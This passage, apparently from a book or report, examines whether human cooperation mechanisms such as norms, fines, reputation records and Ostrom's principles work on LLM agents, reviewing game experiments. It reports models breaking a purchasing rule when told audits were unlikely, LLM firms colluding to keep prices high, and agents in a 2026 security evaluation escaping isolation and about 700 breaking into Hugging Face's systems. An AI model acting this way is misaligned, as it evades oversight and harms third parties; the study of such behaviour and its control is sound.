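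Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues (2017) coordinated a *Registered Replication Report* in which 21 laboratories repeated one of the original studies under a plan fixed in advance. Across all participants, the group under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than the group that had to wait, compared with 8.6 points more in the original data. Among people who kept to the time limits, the only ones Rand and colleagues had counted, the group under time pressure contributed 10.4 points more in the replication and 15.3 points more in the original.

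The two analyses differ because about two thirds of the participants under time pressure missed the deadline. Excluding them leaves people who can read the instructions and decide within ten seconds, and these people may be more cooperative to begin with. Including everyone avoids that problem but dilutes any real effect, because most of the time-pressure group didn't decide in time.

Results from other methods are mixed too. *The Intuitive Cooperation Hypothesis Revisited* (Amanda Kvarven and colleagues, 2020) combined 82 experiments with more than 29,000 participants and found a small overall effect of intuition on cooperation. The effect came entirely from six experiments that told people to rely on emotion when deciding.

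The evidence for a general cooperative reflex is therefore weak. Motives can still matter, since a person can think for an hour and still refuse to cheat because she would feel ashamed. Frank's argument requires her shame to outweigh the gain, but she doesn't have to feel it before she calculates.

### Putting a value on a norm

If shame can outweigh a gain, we can write it into the payoffs. *A Grammar of Institutions* (Crawford and Ostrom, 1995) provides a way to do this. It sorts the statements that make up an institution into shared strategies, norms and rules. "Hauliers hold promised space until departure" is a shared strategy. "Hauliers must hold promised space" is a norm, because it adds an obligation. "Hauliers must hold promised space, or else lose their listing for a month" is a rule, because it adds a sanction.

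A norm has no sanction attached, so people must have other reasons to obey it. Crawford and Ostrom represent these reasons with delta parameters, the values a person attaches to obeying or breaking a norm, apart from material payoffs. They write δᵒ for the change in payoff from obeying, δᵇ for the change from breaking, and Δ for the total. Either change can come from an internal source, such as pride or guilt, or an external one, such as other people's approval or contempt.

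Suppose helping costs 1 and brings no material return. Let δᵒ be the size of the satisfaction from helping and δᵇ the size of the discomfort from refusing. A person helps when

δᵒ + δᵇ > 1

Someone who places a total value of 1.2 on keeping the norm helps without any sanction and comes out 0.2 ahead, whether the 1.2 is all pride, all guilt or a mixture. Someone who values it at 0 doesn't help.

If the authorities catch a fraction p of refusals and impose a fine of 4 on each, the condition for helping becomes 4p + Δ > 1. A person with no attachment to the norm (Δ = 0) then helps only if the authorities catch more than 25 per cent of refusals. For someone with Δ = 0.6, the threshold is 10 per cent. If the cost of helping rises to 1.5, even the person with Δ = 1.2 needs some enforcement, but the threshold is 7.5 per cent, compared with 37.5 per cent for the person with Δ = 0. In a population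 with moral attachments, light policing can therefore sustain cooperation that would otherwise need heavy policing.

The sum holds only if adding a fine leaves Δ unchanged, which isn't always true. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) describes a counterexample. When six day-care centres in Haifa introduced a small fine for parents who collected their children late, late arrivals roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have begun treating lateness as a service they could buy rather than an imposition on the staff. A player whose Δ was always 0 would have no moral attachment to lose, so a small fine could work better on that player than on a conscientious parent.

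Delta parameters are also easy to misuse. If we infer that someone has a high Δ because she helped, and then use her high Δ to explain why she helped, we have learned nothing. The parameter is useful when a value estimated in one situation predicts behaviour in another. For example, someone with an estimated Δ of 1.2 should help when the cost is 1.1 and refuse when it is 1.3.

### Which designs lean on motives

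Designers who want people to cooperate can try to raise Δ or change the material payoffs. In *Social Dilemmas* (1980), Dawes noted that proposed solutions had ranged from imposing a dictator, through coercion that everyone agrees to, to appeals to conscience. The sociologist Peter Kollock divided the solutions into three kinds in *Social Dilemmas: The Anatomy of Cooperation* (1998). Motivational solutions assume that people are not entirely selfish, and they draw on people's concern for others, for instance by building group identity. Strategic solutions assume that players are selfish and keep the rules as they are. They rely on players' ability to influence one another, as tit-for-tat does. Structural solutions change the rules.

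Kollock's categories don't show how much a design depends on motives. Peer punishment counts as structural because somebody has to add it to the game, but it has no effect unless players are willing to give up some of their own payoff to punish others. The table below starts with the designs that depend most on motives.

| Design | Kollock's category | What a purely selfish player does |
|---|---|---|
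| Appealing to conscience or team spirit | Motivational | Ignores the appeal |
| Letting players pay to punish one another | Structural | Leaves the punishing to others |
| Publishing a record of past conduct | Structural, and makes strategic solutions possible | Protects its own record while that pays, but doesn't bother to report on others |
| Keeping the same partners together | Structural, and makes strategic solutions possible | Returns favours while the chance of another round is high enough |
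| Fining every detected breach automatically | Structural | Complies when the expected fine exceeds the gain from cheating |

The formal sanctions in *Institutional AI* belong in the last row.

The freight marketplace's public record is in the middle of the table because it depends on someone supplying the entries. Reporting a broken deal takes effort and mainly helps traders who come later. A human trader may do it anyway, out of anger at a haulier who let her down or gratitude to a reliable one. Agents with no such motive, and no instruction to file reports, would leave the record empty. The owner could avoid this by having the marketplace log deliveries and payments itself.

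## When does a functional analogy justify borrowing a human mechanism?

If the marketplace logs deliveries and payments itself, a few lines of code do a job that anger and gratitude do among human traders, which is to get broken deals into the record. The owner who makes this swap relies on a functional analogy, the claim that two unlike things play the same causal role, so that what we know of one can guide the design of the other. Designers who borrow human mechanisms for AI agents usually rely on an argument like this:

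1. A mechanism M sustains cooperation among people because something in it plays a role R.
2. We can describe R without referring to feelings.
3. Something in the agent or its surroundings can play R.
4. So M should sustain cooperation among agents too.

Step 1 is an empirical claim about people, and it is false if M works for some other reason. The Haifa day-care centres seem to have made this mistake when they fined late parents, because many parents had apparently been punctual out of a sense of duty.

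Step 2 is conceptual. We test it by writing the description of R and checking whether it omits anything the effect depends on, because a vague description makes the analogy look better than it is. "Tends to punish thieves" is an incomplete description of the role that anger plays for Frank's briefcase owner, because the thief must also know in advance that the owner will sue even at a loss. We can add that without mentioning anger, so step 2 still holds, but step 3 becomes harder to satisfy because the agent now needs a disposition that others can check.

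Step 3 is empirical again, and it can fail even when the mechanism looks the same from outside. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports simulations of a public goods game with costly punishment. The option to punish raised final-round contributions by about 12 units among people, but the same option slightly lowered contributions among the simulated agents, by between 0.25 and 2.32 units depending on the size of the model. The models with reported punishment patterns were small, and software had to convert their written answers into numbers, so larger models may do better.

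Step 4 doesn't strictly follow from the earlier steps, because M may need several roles filled at once. Punishment needs someone willing to give up some of their own payoff to punish, a way of directing the punishment at free riders, and a punished player who then contributes more. In several of the simulated groups, agents that contributed more attracted more punishment, so willingness to punish would not have helped. The argument still gives a reason to expect M to work, but the strength of that reason depends on whether M needs anything besides R.

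### Rules with an "or else"

The role of formal sanctions is to make the penalty for breaking a rule outweigh the gain. *Institutional AI* applies the argument to them because this role doesn't depend on delta parameters, which AI systems may lack.

*Institutional AI* writes its rules in Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, known as ADICO after its five parts. The rule about freight space divides up like this:

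| Part | Question | In the freight rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute | Whom does it cover? | Hauliers |
| Deontic | Must they, may they, or must they not? | must |
| Aim | Do what? | hold promised space |
| Condition | When? | until departure |
| Or else | What happens otherwise? | or lose their listing for a month |

On this view, developers who train a model to behave well or write a prohibition into its prompt give it only a norm, with no "or else" (a penalty for breaking it). The model may override the norm when it conflicts with the model's goal. The remedy is to attach a penalty outside the model.

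A *governance graph* does this. It maps the standings an agent can have and the permitted moves between them. In the most detailed version the paper draws, an agent can be active, warned, fined or suspended. Each move has a trigger, and the designer can also set the penalty's size and duration and how soon the same move can happen again. A public, machine-readable file called the manifest contains the rules. One program, the Oracle, compares the agents' logged actions and messages with the manifest, and another, the Controller, applies the penalties.

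If the haulier's agent resells space it has promised, the Oracle finds the breach in the marketplace's logs, and the Controller moves the agent from active to warned, which brings closer monitoring. A second breach brings a fine, and a third brings suspension, which limits what the agent can do. To recover its standing, a warned agent can join a compliance programme, a fined one can earn credit by helping others, and a suspended one can apply for restoration. A simpler graph with only two standings, active and suspended, needs about three settings, but it imposes the same suspension for a small pricing anomaly as for systematic manipulation.

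The paper claims that the same graph can govern hand-written programs, trained game-players and LLM agents because it acts only on their visible behavior, which doesn't require looking inside the model.

### How large the sanction must be

The condition for a sanction to work is easy to prove. Suppose every other player keeps the rule. A player who also keeps it earns v, and one who breaks it in the most profitable way earns v + g, where g is the gain from deviating. If every breach costs the player a sanction S, breaking the rule pays v + g − S. This is less than v when

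S > g

If S exceeds the largest gain open to any player, nobody can profit by deviating alone, so universal compliance is an equilibrium.

In the four-player public goods game, a lone free rider finishes with 22 units instead of 16, so g = 6. With a sanction of 7, the free rider finishes with 15 and would have done better to contribute. A player who keeps back only some units gains 0.6 for each, so a sanction above 6 also outweighs these smaller gains.

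The gain from not contributing in this game is the same whatever the others do, so a sanction above 6 makes contributing the best choice even when the others free ride. *Institutional AI* claims this stronger result, known as dominance, for well-designed institutions in general, but its proof doesn't establish that. When the gain from breaking the rule depends on what others do, the proof shows only that nobody profits by being the first to break it.

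The proof also assumes that the Oracle catches every breach. If it catches a fraction p, the expected sanction is pS and the condition becomes

S > g/p

The sanction must exceed 12 if the Oracle catches half of all breaches, and 60 if it catches a tenth. The Controller can't collect that much from a free rider who has only 22, so fines within a single round can deter free riding only if the Oracle catches more than 27 per cent of breaches.

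False alarms raise the required sanction further. If the Oracle wrongly accuses a fraction q of the players who comply, those who comply lose qS on average, and the condition becomes (p − q)S > g. With half of breaches caught and a tenth of compliant players accused, the sanction must exceed 15, and each compliant player loses an average of more than 1.5 units a round to false accusations.

### Whether the sanction matters to the agent

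All these formulas subtract S from a score, which changes nothing for an agent that doesn't act on its score, such as Axelrod's tit-for-tat program. Dai (2024) goes further in *Beyond Personhood*, arguing that holding something responsible means acting to shape its later conduct, for example by penalising it, and that it isn't clear any such action exists for a language model. Developers can retrain the model, but they then need to decide what its best behaviour would be, which is the question they started with.

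Dai draws on an older argument by the philosopher Charles Taylor, who held that the crucial thing about agents is that "things matter to them". A payroll computer has a purpose only because its owners use it to calculate wages. If someone used the same program to work out the digits of pi, the computer would be doing that instead. On this view, an LLM agent's purposes also belong to other people, so a fine takes away nothing that the agent itself wants.

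The best reply is that deterrence doesn't need the agent to want anything in Taylor's sense. According to *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal penalty works if it helps or hinders the agent's goals and the agent learns of it while operating. The haulier's agent is instructed to maximise revenue. A fine reduces revenue, so an agent that follows its instruction competently will avoid the fine, wherever the instruction came from and whether or not the agent feels anything. This answers Taylor's point as far as deterrence goes, but the sanction's effect then depends on the prompt. If the haulier changes the instruction to filling every lorry at any price, the same fine may not deter the agent.

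Researchers have to measure whether a given model meets the condition. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as purchasing assistants at a simulated company, with an instruction to keep costs down. A state regulation required suppliers to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400. When the prompt stated the rule as a requirement and mentioned no penalty, ten models obeyed every time. When the researchers added that audits were unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, five models still obeyed every time, but Gemini 3 Flash obeyed in only 34 per cent of trials and Gemma 4 31B in 48 per cent.

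The economic theory of deterrence, which Okamoto and colleagues take from Gary Becker, predicts that an agent will comply when the expected penalty exceeds the gain. It correctly predicts that a small, unlikely fine won't stop an agent trying to cut costs. But it also predicts violations when there is no fine, and those hardly occurred. The two Google models behaved more like the Haifa parents, obeying the rule when there was no fine and weighing the fine against the gain when there was one. The sentence that introduced the fine also revealed that enforcement was weak, so the experiment can't show whether the fine or the information about audits changed their behaviour.

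In another version, the prompt said that certification was optional but that an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. If more than a third of purchases were audited, buying certified goods would be cheaper on average. GPT-OSS-120B bought them in every trial and Gemini 3 Flash in 18 per cent of trials. The uncertified suppliers also delivered sooner and offered better quality, so a model that rarely bought certified goods may still have considered the fine. Still, both models were told of a penalty relevant to their assigned goal, and they responded very differently.

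The proof, like the sum with delta parameters, assumes that a penalty leaves the agent's other reasons for complying intact. If the penalty removes one of those reasons, it can satisfy S > g and still fail to make the agent comply.

A sanction can also work when the agent doesn't care about it. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) includes measures such as cutting an agent's communication channels, revoking its tools and removing it from the network. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for knowledge bases that AI agents write together, explains why such measures are needed. Agents that keep no memory between sessions and have little social standing to lose won't respond reliably to deterrence. Limits on how often they can post slow the harm, suspension contains it, and a notice to the agent's operator brings in someone who can fix the fault.

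Suspended standing in the governance graph also works by containment, since an agent that can't list freight space can't break its promises about it. Unlike deterrence, containment doesn't require the agent to have goals, and it doesn't depend on the proof that S > g. But it can't prevent the first breach, because it begins only in response to one.

The direct evidence for the framework comes from a companion paper, also titled *Institutional AI*. Pairs of LLM agents ran firms and repeatedly chose how much of several goods to produce, with prices falling as output rose. Without intervention, the agents often divided the goods between them and kept prices high. The researchers scored the severity of this collusion in tiers and compared three conditions, with 90 runs of each. The governance graph lowered the average tier from 3.1 to 1.8 and cut severe collusion from 50 per cent of runs to 5.6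 per cent. A written prohibition in the prompt made no reliable difference.

This shows that the whole package changed the agents' conduct, but not that lost payoff was the reason, because agents under the graph also had public rules and visible enforcement. Adding a condition in which the researchers announced fines but never collected them would help separate these explanations. Announced sanctions can go unenforced in practice. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents adopted a rule that would "automatically" correct low contributions, but nothing in the simulation carried it out, and the agents just read the rule and decided whether to follow it. The market experiment also used sanctions to break up cooperation between two firms that harmed their customers, which leaves open how well the same sanctions would sustain cooperation that people want.

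### Ostrom's principles for shared resources

Sanctions are only one of the ways human communities manage shared resources. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared field studies of fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users governed themselves, and identified eight design principles in *Governing the Commons* (1990). According to *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), long-lasting institutions tended to share these principles and failed ones tended to violate them. Harré's *From Firms to Computation* (2025) proposes an AI counterpart for each. The middle column below follows Harré's summary and the one in *Addressing Negative Commons Governance with Positive Commons Principles* (2026).

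| Principle | In a human commons | Harré's AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows what the resource is and who may use it | Documents set out what people and AI systems each have authority to do |
| Fit with local conditions | Limits on use suit the particular resource | AI systems adapt to local knowledge and practice |
| Collective choice | Those whom the rules affect can help change them | Those whom AI outputs affect take part in design and governance |
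| Monitoring | Monitors answer to the users | Stakeholders can see how AI systems behave and with what effects |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties grow with the seriousness of the breach | Responses range from mild correction to deactivation |
| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | People can dispute and override AI decisions |
| Right to organise | Outside authorities let users govern themselves | Outside authorities respect and support local AI governance |
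| Nested levels | Larger systems have several layers of governance | Governance runs from single deployments to industry standards |

Harré adds three more: transparent algorithms, procedures for keeping AI objectives in line with those of the whole institution, and controlled experiments.

The case for carrying the principles over is that they change what each participant gains by cooperating. Harré demonstrates this for graduated sanctions with a prisoner's dilemma whose payoffs are years in jail. If both players cooperate, each serves one year; if both defect, each serves two. If only one defects, the defector goes free and the other serves three. Defecting therefore saves a player one year whatever the other does. The sanction adds λk years for each defection, where k is the player's count of defections and λ sets the severity. Once λk exceeds 1, the penalty is greater than the year saved,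 so cooperating is better whatever the other player does.

Suppose λ is 0.4 and k counts earlier defections. The first defection adds no penalty, the second adds 0.4 years and the third adds 0.8, all less than the year saved by defecting. The fourth adds 1.2 years, which is more than it saves. Harré expects forward-looking AI agents to avoid building up a count even while the penalties are small. The payoffs alone don't support this, because the count matters only to a player who defects again. A calculating agent facing a partner who never retaliates would defect three times and then cooperate for good.

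Among people, mild first penalties work better than these payoffs suggest. Harré describes how lobster fishers in Maine defend their harbours' territories. They start with a verbal warning, then interfere with traps, destroy gear and finally shut the offender out. The warning costs the offender no money, but it can work because he learns that his neighbours are watching and he has to go on living among them. An AI agent can receive the message that others are watching, but it may have nothing that corresponds to having to live among them.

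The Maine fishery supports step 1 of the argument, the claim about people, so Harré's other examples have to support step 3. The closest is automated trading, where exchanges and firms use circuit breakers and position limits to stop programs that cross a risk threshold. These restrain AI systems by blocking their trades, so they are evidence for containment. Harré's table also changes who makes the rules. In Ostrom's communities, the people who use the resource help make the rules and face the penalties, whereas in the table people make the rules and AI systems face the penalties. If villagers accept sanctions partly because they had a say in the rules, that reason doesn't carry over to AI systems.

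The eight principles may also leave out something that every human community has. *Governance by Design* (2026) points out that none of them directly covers preserving values, teaching newcomers how to behave or forming a moral community. Ostrom had little need to list what the successful and failed communities she studied had in common. They all consisted of people who could feel shame and raise children to keep promises, so comparing them could show only what made the difference among people with those capacities. A population of AI agents could follow all eight principles and still lack those capacities.

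### Törnberg's seven principles

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, is more careful about this gap. He proposes seven principles, drawn partly from Ostrom and partly from work on how groups produce reliable knowledge, and says that principles from human institutions "cannot simply be assumed to work" for AI agents. His running example is science done by AI agents:

1. *Reciprocal contributions.* Agents that submit papers must also review them.
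2. *Accountable authority.* Editors keep their powers only if they perform well, and others can appeal against their decisions.
3. *Separate functions.* Journals judge whether a finding is sound separately from how much attention it deserves.
4. *Independent judgement.* Reviewers come from different operators and, where possible, different model families.
5. *Criticism and correction.* Journals reward replications and keep the published record open to revision.
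6. *Human direction.* People set the goals and acceptable risks, while agents choose their methods.
7. *Learning.* Designers compare rules by experiment and revise them.

The first principle replaces a human motive with a rule. Researchers review one another's papers without pay partly because their profession expects it. Agents have no such established obligation and can produce papers much faster than anyone can check them, so Törnberg suggests that operators earn credits by reviewing and spend them on submissions. Credits can get reviews done, but he warns that they may also encourage shallow reviews or deals between operators.

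The fourth principle shows how a role can go unfilled even when every position is occupied. Three human reviewers who agree provide more evidence than one, because their mistakes are partly independent. Suppose each reviewer misses a particular error 20 per cent of the time. If their misses are fully independent, all three miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. If the reviewers are three copies of one model that always make the same mistakes, they still miss it 20 per cent of the time, and the journal gains nothing from the second and third.

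Törnberg would also hold the people or organisations that operate the agents accountable, since an agent's own name may not last. He proposes testing each principle by running populations of agents with the same models, tasks and resources under different rules. Social scientists can rarely do this with human communities, which differ in their members and histories as well as their institutions. He runs MoltJournal, an online journal for AI agents that puts five of the principles into practice, and offers it as an illustration of how to build such institutions.

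He also wants these experiments to measure whether agents stick to the goals people gave them, separately from how much they achieve. In July 2026, around 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during an OpenAI security evaluation found a way to communicate. They divided up tasks and developed shared conventions, and about 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. They cooperated without anyone borrowing a human mechanism to make them do so, and they would have scored highly on a test that measured only cooperation.

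### What a definition can't establish

Such tests are needed even if LLM systems are agents, because sanctions and reputations that work on human agents may not work on LLMs. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent as a system that has states representing its surroundings, states specifying how it needs those surroundings to be, and the capacity to act when the two don't match. An LLM arguably qualifies, since its weights and current activity represent things, its prompt and training give it a goal, and it acts by producing text. But Dai argues that meeting the definition doesn't entitle us to assume that anything else we believe about human agents is true of LLMs.

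A robot arm that moves a bowl to the sink also meets the definition, but announcing a fine would not deter it from dropping the bowl. Sanctions deter people because people have features the definition doesn't mention, such as the ability to learn of a penalty and weigh it against a gain. Dai criticizes research that puts moral dilemmas to language models as though they were people, but the objection applies equally to cooperation.

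This does not weaken a functional argument that has its own evidence for step 3. *How to Count AIs* relies partly on the definition when it concludes that incentives can work on goal-seeking AI systems. It also suggests that sceptics change an agent's expected payoffs and observe what happens, which is a sounder basis for its claim.

### A test for borrowed mechanisms

Anyone who proposes to borrow a human mechanism should therefore be able to name the role it plays, what fills that role among people, what is supposed to fill it among agents, and an intervention that would show whether it does. The intervention should change the role while leaving the rest of the mechanism in place. For four of the mechanisms discussed so far, the answers might be:

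| Mechanism | Role | Filled among people by | Filled among agents by | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public record | Makes a broken deal cost future orders | Concern for later trade | A harness that shows the agent its record, and a goal that includes later revenue | Keep the record on display, but tell the agent that other traders can no longer see it |
| Reports on cheats | Get broken deals into the record | Anger and gratitude | The marketplace's own logs | Break some deals on purpose and check for the entries |
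| Fine | Makes a breach cost more than it gains | Dislike of losing money | A goal that the fine sets back | Move the fine from below the gain to above it |
| Peer review | Finds errors the author missed | Reviewers with different training | Models from different families | Plant known errors and compare mixed panels with copies of one model |

A pass applies only to the models tested. In *Is There Any Social Principle for LLM-Based Agents?*, Bai, Zhang and Chen (2023) expected the social principles of AI agents to overlap with human ones because the models learn from human text. But they thought the two could converge or diverge depending on how developers shape later models. The owner of the marketplace would therefore need to repeat the test when traders switch to new models.

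To test the fine, suppose the haulier's agent gains £200 by reselling promised space and the marketplace detects every breach. The owner could run the same agents with no fine, a £100 fine and a £300 fine. If breaches fall only at £300, the fine works as the proof says it should. If they fall equally at £100 and £300, the agents are probably responding to the existence of a penalty, and the owner can't rely on its size to deter them. If breaches don't change at all, nothing in the agents fills the role that the fine depends on, and the owner should turn to suspension. If they rise at £100, the fine has weakened some other reason the agents had for keeping their promises, and a plain rule with no fine may work better.

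## Do LLM agents behave like people in the same dilemmas?

To find out whether agents act as people do, researchers usually rerun a human experiment with LLM agents, keeping the payoffs and most of the instructions. They then have to decide what to compare, because agents can match people's average level of cooperation without matching how individuals behave. A match in one game may also disappear when the researchers change the model or reword the prompt.

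### The same total from different players

Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They used LLM agents to rerun the network experiment that had involved more than 1,200 people, and compared individual players as well as totals. In each round, a player chose one of two colours for all their neighbours at once. Green, the cooperative choice, earned 7 units from each neighbour who also chose green. Brown earned 10 units from each green neighbour. Neither colour earned anything from a brown neighbour. A player with four green neighbours made 28 units by cooperating and 40 by defecting. In the prompt, the researchers told each agent to maximise its own earnings and said that its neighbours were human, although they were all agents. They included the results of the previous round but not of earlier ones.

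The researchers first tried nine open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on a grid where each of 625 players had four neighbours. The models cooperated at very different rates. Llama 4 came closest to the human average, so the researchers used it for the rest of the study. Its average on the grid is weak evidence that LLMs resemble people, because with nine such different models, one was likely to be close to the human average. Its other results are stronger evidence. Its average stayed within 10 percentage points of the human one on both networks, with fixed or changing neighbours, and its cooperation fell in the early rounds and then levelled off, as it had among people.

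Individual agents generally differed less from one another than individual people did. On the grid with fixed neighbours, people's cooperation rates had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 17 points, compared with 7 for the agents. With changing neighbours, the figures were 21 and 5. The agents' narrow spread isn't surprising, since they were all copies of one model given similar prompts. Varying the randomness of the model's output made little difference, and neither did telling agents that they were high-school students. People and agents had similar spreads only on the irregular network with fixed neighbours, where some players had two neighbours and others had as many as sixteen.

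The agents also responded to their neighbours differently from people. The researchers calculated how likely players were to cooperate, given their own last move and the share of their neighbours who had just cooperated. On the grid with fixed neighbours, after cooperating, the agents' probability of doing so again differed from people's by an average of 39 percentage points. After a defection, the average gap was 22 points, and having more cooperative neighbours shifted the agents' probability of cooperating in the opposite direction to people's. Results were similar across twenty runs of the simulation. Replacing a fifth of the agents with players that chose at random narrowed the 39-point gap to 25, so erratic human players may account for some of the mismatch, but not most of it.

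Two populations can have the same overall rate of cooperation for different reasons, and so respond differently to the same change. Suppose traders in two markets keep 40 per cent of their deals. In the first market, 40 per cent of the traders keep every deal and the rest keep none. In the second, every trader keeps a random 40 per cent. If both markets expel traders who keep fewer than a fifth of their deals, the rate in the first rises to 100 per cent, while the rate in the second barely changes. In a third market with the same rate, traders might copy whatever their last partner did, and a few reliable newcomers could then raise the rate more than any expulsion would.

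An owner who knew only the 40 per cent figure couldn't choose between these policies. For the same reason, matching totals are poor evidence that the same cause produced them. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues accept that matching totals may help to forecast a total under conditions close to the original experiment, but not to predict how individuals will respond to new incentives.

### How much the future matters

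Averaging over several models can mislead in a similar way. In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) gave six models a repeated prisoner's dilemma that the economist Pedro Dal Bó had run with people in 2005, keeping close to his instructions and incentives. Each player earned 65 points if both cooperated and 35 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 100 and the cooperator 10. Against a partner who never cooperates again after a defection, cooperating is worthwhile only if the chance of another round exceeds about 54 per cent.

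The researchers set that chance at 0, 50 and 75 per cent, so their settings fell on both sides of the threshold, unlike those of Tewolde and colleagues. They ran two sessions, with the settings in opposite orders. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices.

| | No further round | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9 | 27 | 38 |
| Average of the six models | 33 | 38 | 38 |
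| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63 | 65 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 31 | 48 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 23 | 14 |
| o1 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

At a 75 per cent chance of another round, people and models both averaged 38 per cent cooperation. GPT-4o was the only model near that figure. The two Claude models cooperated a great deal and the other three hardly at all, which brought the models' average level with the human one. Cooperation rose by 28 points among people, and no model came close to that increase.

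o1 and DeepSeek-R1 defected almost constantly, which can be rational even at 75 per cent, because a player who expects its partner to defect does best by defecting too. Claude 3.5's choices are harder to explain as calculation, since it always cooperated when its partner had no further round in which to repay it.

### One model near people, another near equilibrium

The best evidence that LLM agents behave like people comes from one-off games. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, tested three small open models on 121 two-player games that more than 500 visitors to a Barcelona games festival had played in 2014. Mutual cooperation always earned each player 10 points, and mutual defection 5. Depending on the game, exploiting a cooperator earned 5 to 15 points and being exploited earned 0 to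 10. The prompt avoided words such as "cooperate" and "opponent", offered 10 euros a point and stressed that only a player's own points counted towards its prize. Each model played each game 20 times.

Across the games, Llama 3.1 8B's cooperation rates correlated with people's at 0.89. Qwen2.5 7B's rates correlated with the Nash equilibrium at 0.93. Mistral 7B resembled neither and cooperated 72 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent for people.

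The 0.89 correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the equilibrium predictions also correlated with people's choices, at 0.78. Only 25 of the 121 games are prisoner's dilemmas. In another 25, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does, so a model can score fairly well just by telling the two kinds apart.

The researchers also had to work to produce this likeness. When they asked Llama for a one-word answer, its choices looked almost random. The human pattern emerged after they had it compare the payoffs step by step and used Qwen to filter out answers with faulty logic. They chose among versions of these instructions by checking how often models cooperated when that was the only sensible choice, so they didn't fit the prompt directly to the human results. However, they counted the choices of people at the festival even if those people were confused.

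The human pattern is an average over different types of people. The original study sorted its participants into types, including 17 per cent who always cooperated and 30 per cent, the "envious", who cooperated only when this couldn't leave them worse off than the other player. Llama cooperated most in exactly the games where the envious would. Cera Palatsi and colleagues tried to reproduce only the behaviour of the population, and their result doesn't show that Llama's answers contain the same mixture of types.

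### Partners who stay and partners who change

Han and colleagues found in 2024 that GPT-4, unlike people, cooperated less when it kept the same partners. GPT-3.5 cooperated about half the time regardless of the payoffs and number of neighbours. They ran each condition five times and told the models to get as many points as possible.

GPT-4's reversal doesn't seem to come from ignoring its neighbours. In a separate test, the researchers surrounded an agent with four cooperators and replaced three of them with defectors in stages. GPT-4 and Claude cooperated at high rates at first but hardly at all by the end. A model can therefore respond to its neighbours' defection and still not cooperate more when its partners stay the same.

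Later models give mixed results. On the grid, Llama 4 cooperated in 29 per cent of rounds with fixed neighbours and 24 per cent with changing ones, compared with 37 and 29 per cent for people. Llama 4's pattern reversed on the irregular network, so even a single model doesn't respond consistently.

In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) compared five small open models with people over 100 rounds. In the prompt, they described the agent as a human with limited ability to work out the best strategy and told it to maximise its total points. People cooperated 56 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 per cent with changing partners. Qwen2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both conditions, Gemma 7B cooperated 93 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 88 per cent with changing ones, and Falcon 7B stayed above 87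 per cent in both. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi Mini cooperated more when partners changed. Phi Mini's rate rose from 28 to 50 per cent, so even the least cooperative model cooperated far more than people did with changing partners.

These figures should be read with caution. Each seems to come from a single run. The "changing partners" were a copy of the same model without memory, and the other agent was told in its prompt that its opponent would change. The cooperative option also always came first in the prompt, so a model that tended to pick the first option would have looked generous.

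Newer models thus don't all repeat GPT-4's reversal, but in these studies none gained as much from lasting partners as people did. The recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested cooperated far more in repeated games than in single encounters, so a continuing relationship can greatly increase an agent's cooperation. That result doesn't establish what happens on a network, where each choice affects several neighbours at once.

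### Reasoning and generosity

People may cooperate on impulse and become selfish when they reflect, although the evidence for this is weak. Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, looked for a similar pattern in LLMs. Groups of four played a one-off public goods game where each player either contributed 100 points or kept them. Contributions were doubled and split equally among the four players, so a contributor got back only 50 of its own 100 points. The prompt gave the model no goal, and the researchers ran 100 trials of each condition.

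GPT-4o contributed in 96 per cent of trials when it answered directly. Making it write out five or six steps of reasoning first cut contributions by about 60 per cent, and with fifteen steps it contributed in only 33 per cent of trials. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut contributions by 58 per cent.

The researchers then compared models with and without built-in reasoning. They added a prisoner's dilemma and two tests of costly punishment, in which a model could give up 6 points to make another player lose 30. That player had failed to return the model's generosity in one test and had taken points from a third player in the other. Each cell gives the percentage without reasoning, then with it.

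| Models compared | Public goods | Prisoner's dilemma | Punishing own partner | Punishing for a third player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 96 → 20 | 95 → 16 | 13 → 4 | 98 → 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 100 → 2 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 74 | 100 → 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 23 → 0 | 3 → 0 | 90 → 79 | 95 → 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 99 → 93 | 100 → 96 | fell | rose |

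Cooperation fell in every pair, while the effect on punishment depended on the test and the model family. In ten-round public goods games, o1 also reduced GPT-4o's cooperation. In groups with two of each, GPT-4o initially cooperated 95 per cent of the time and o1 20 per cent, but overall cooperation ended below 50 per cent. o1 earned more than GPT-4o in these mixed groups. But groups of four o1 agents averaged only 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of four GPT-4o agents, so reasoning helped an agent only when it could exploit more cooperative agents.

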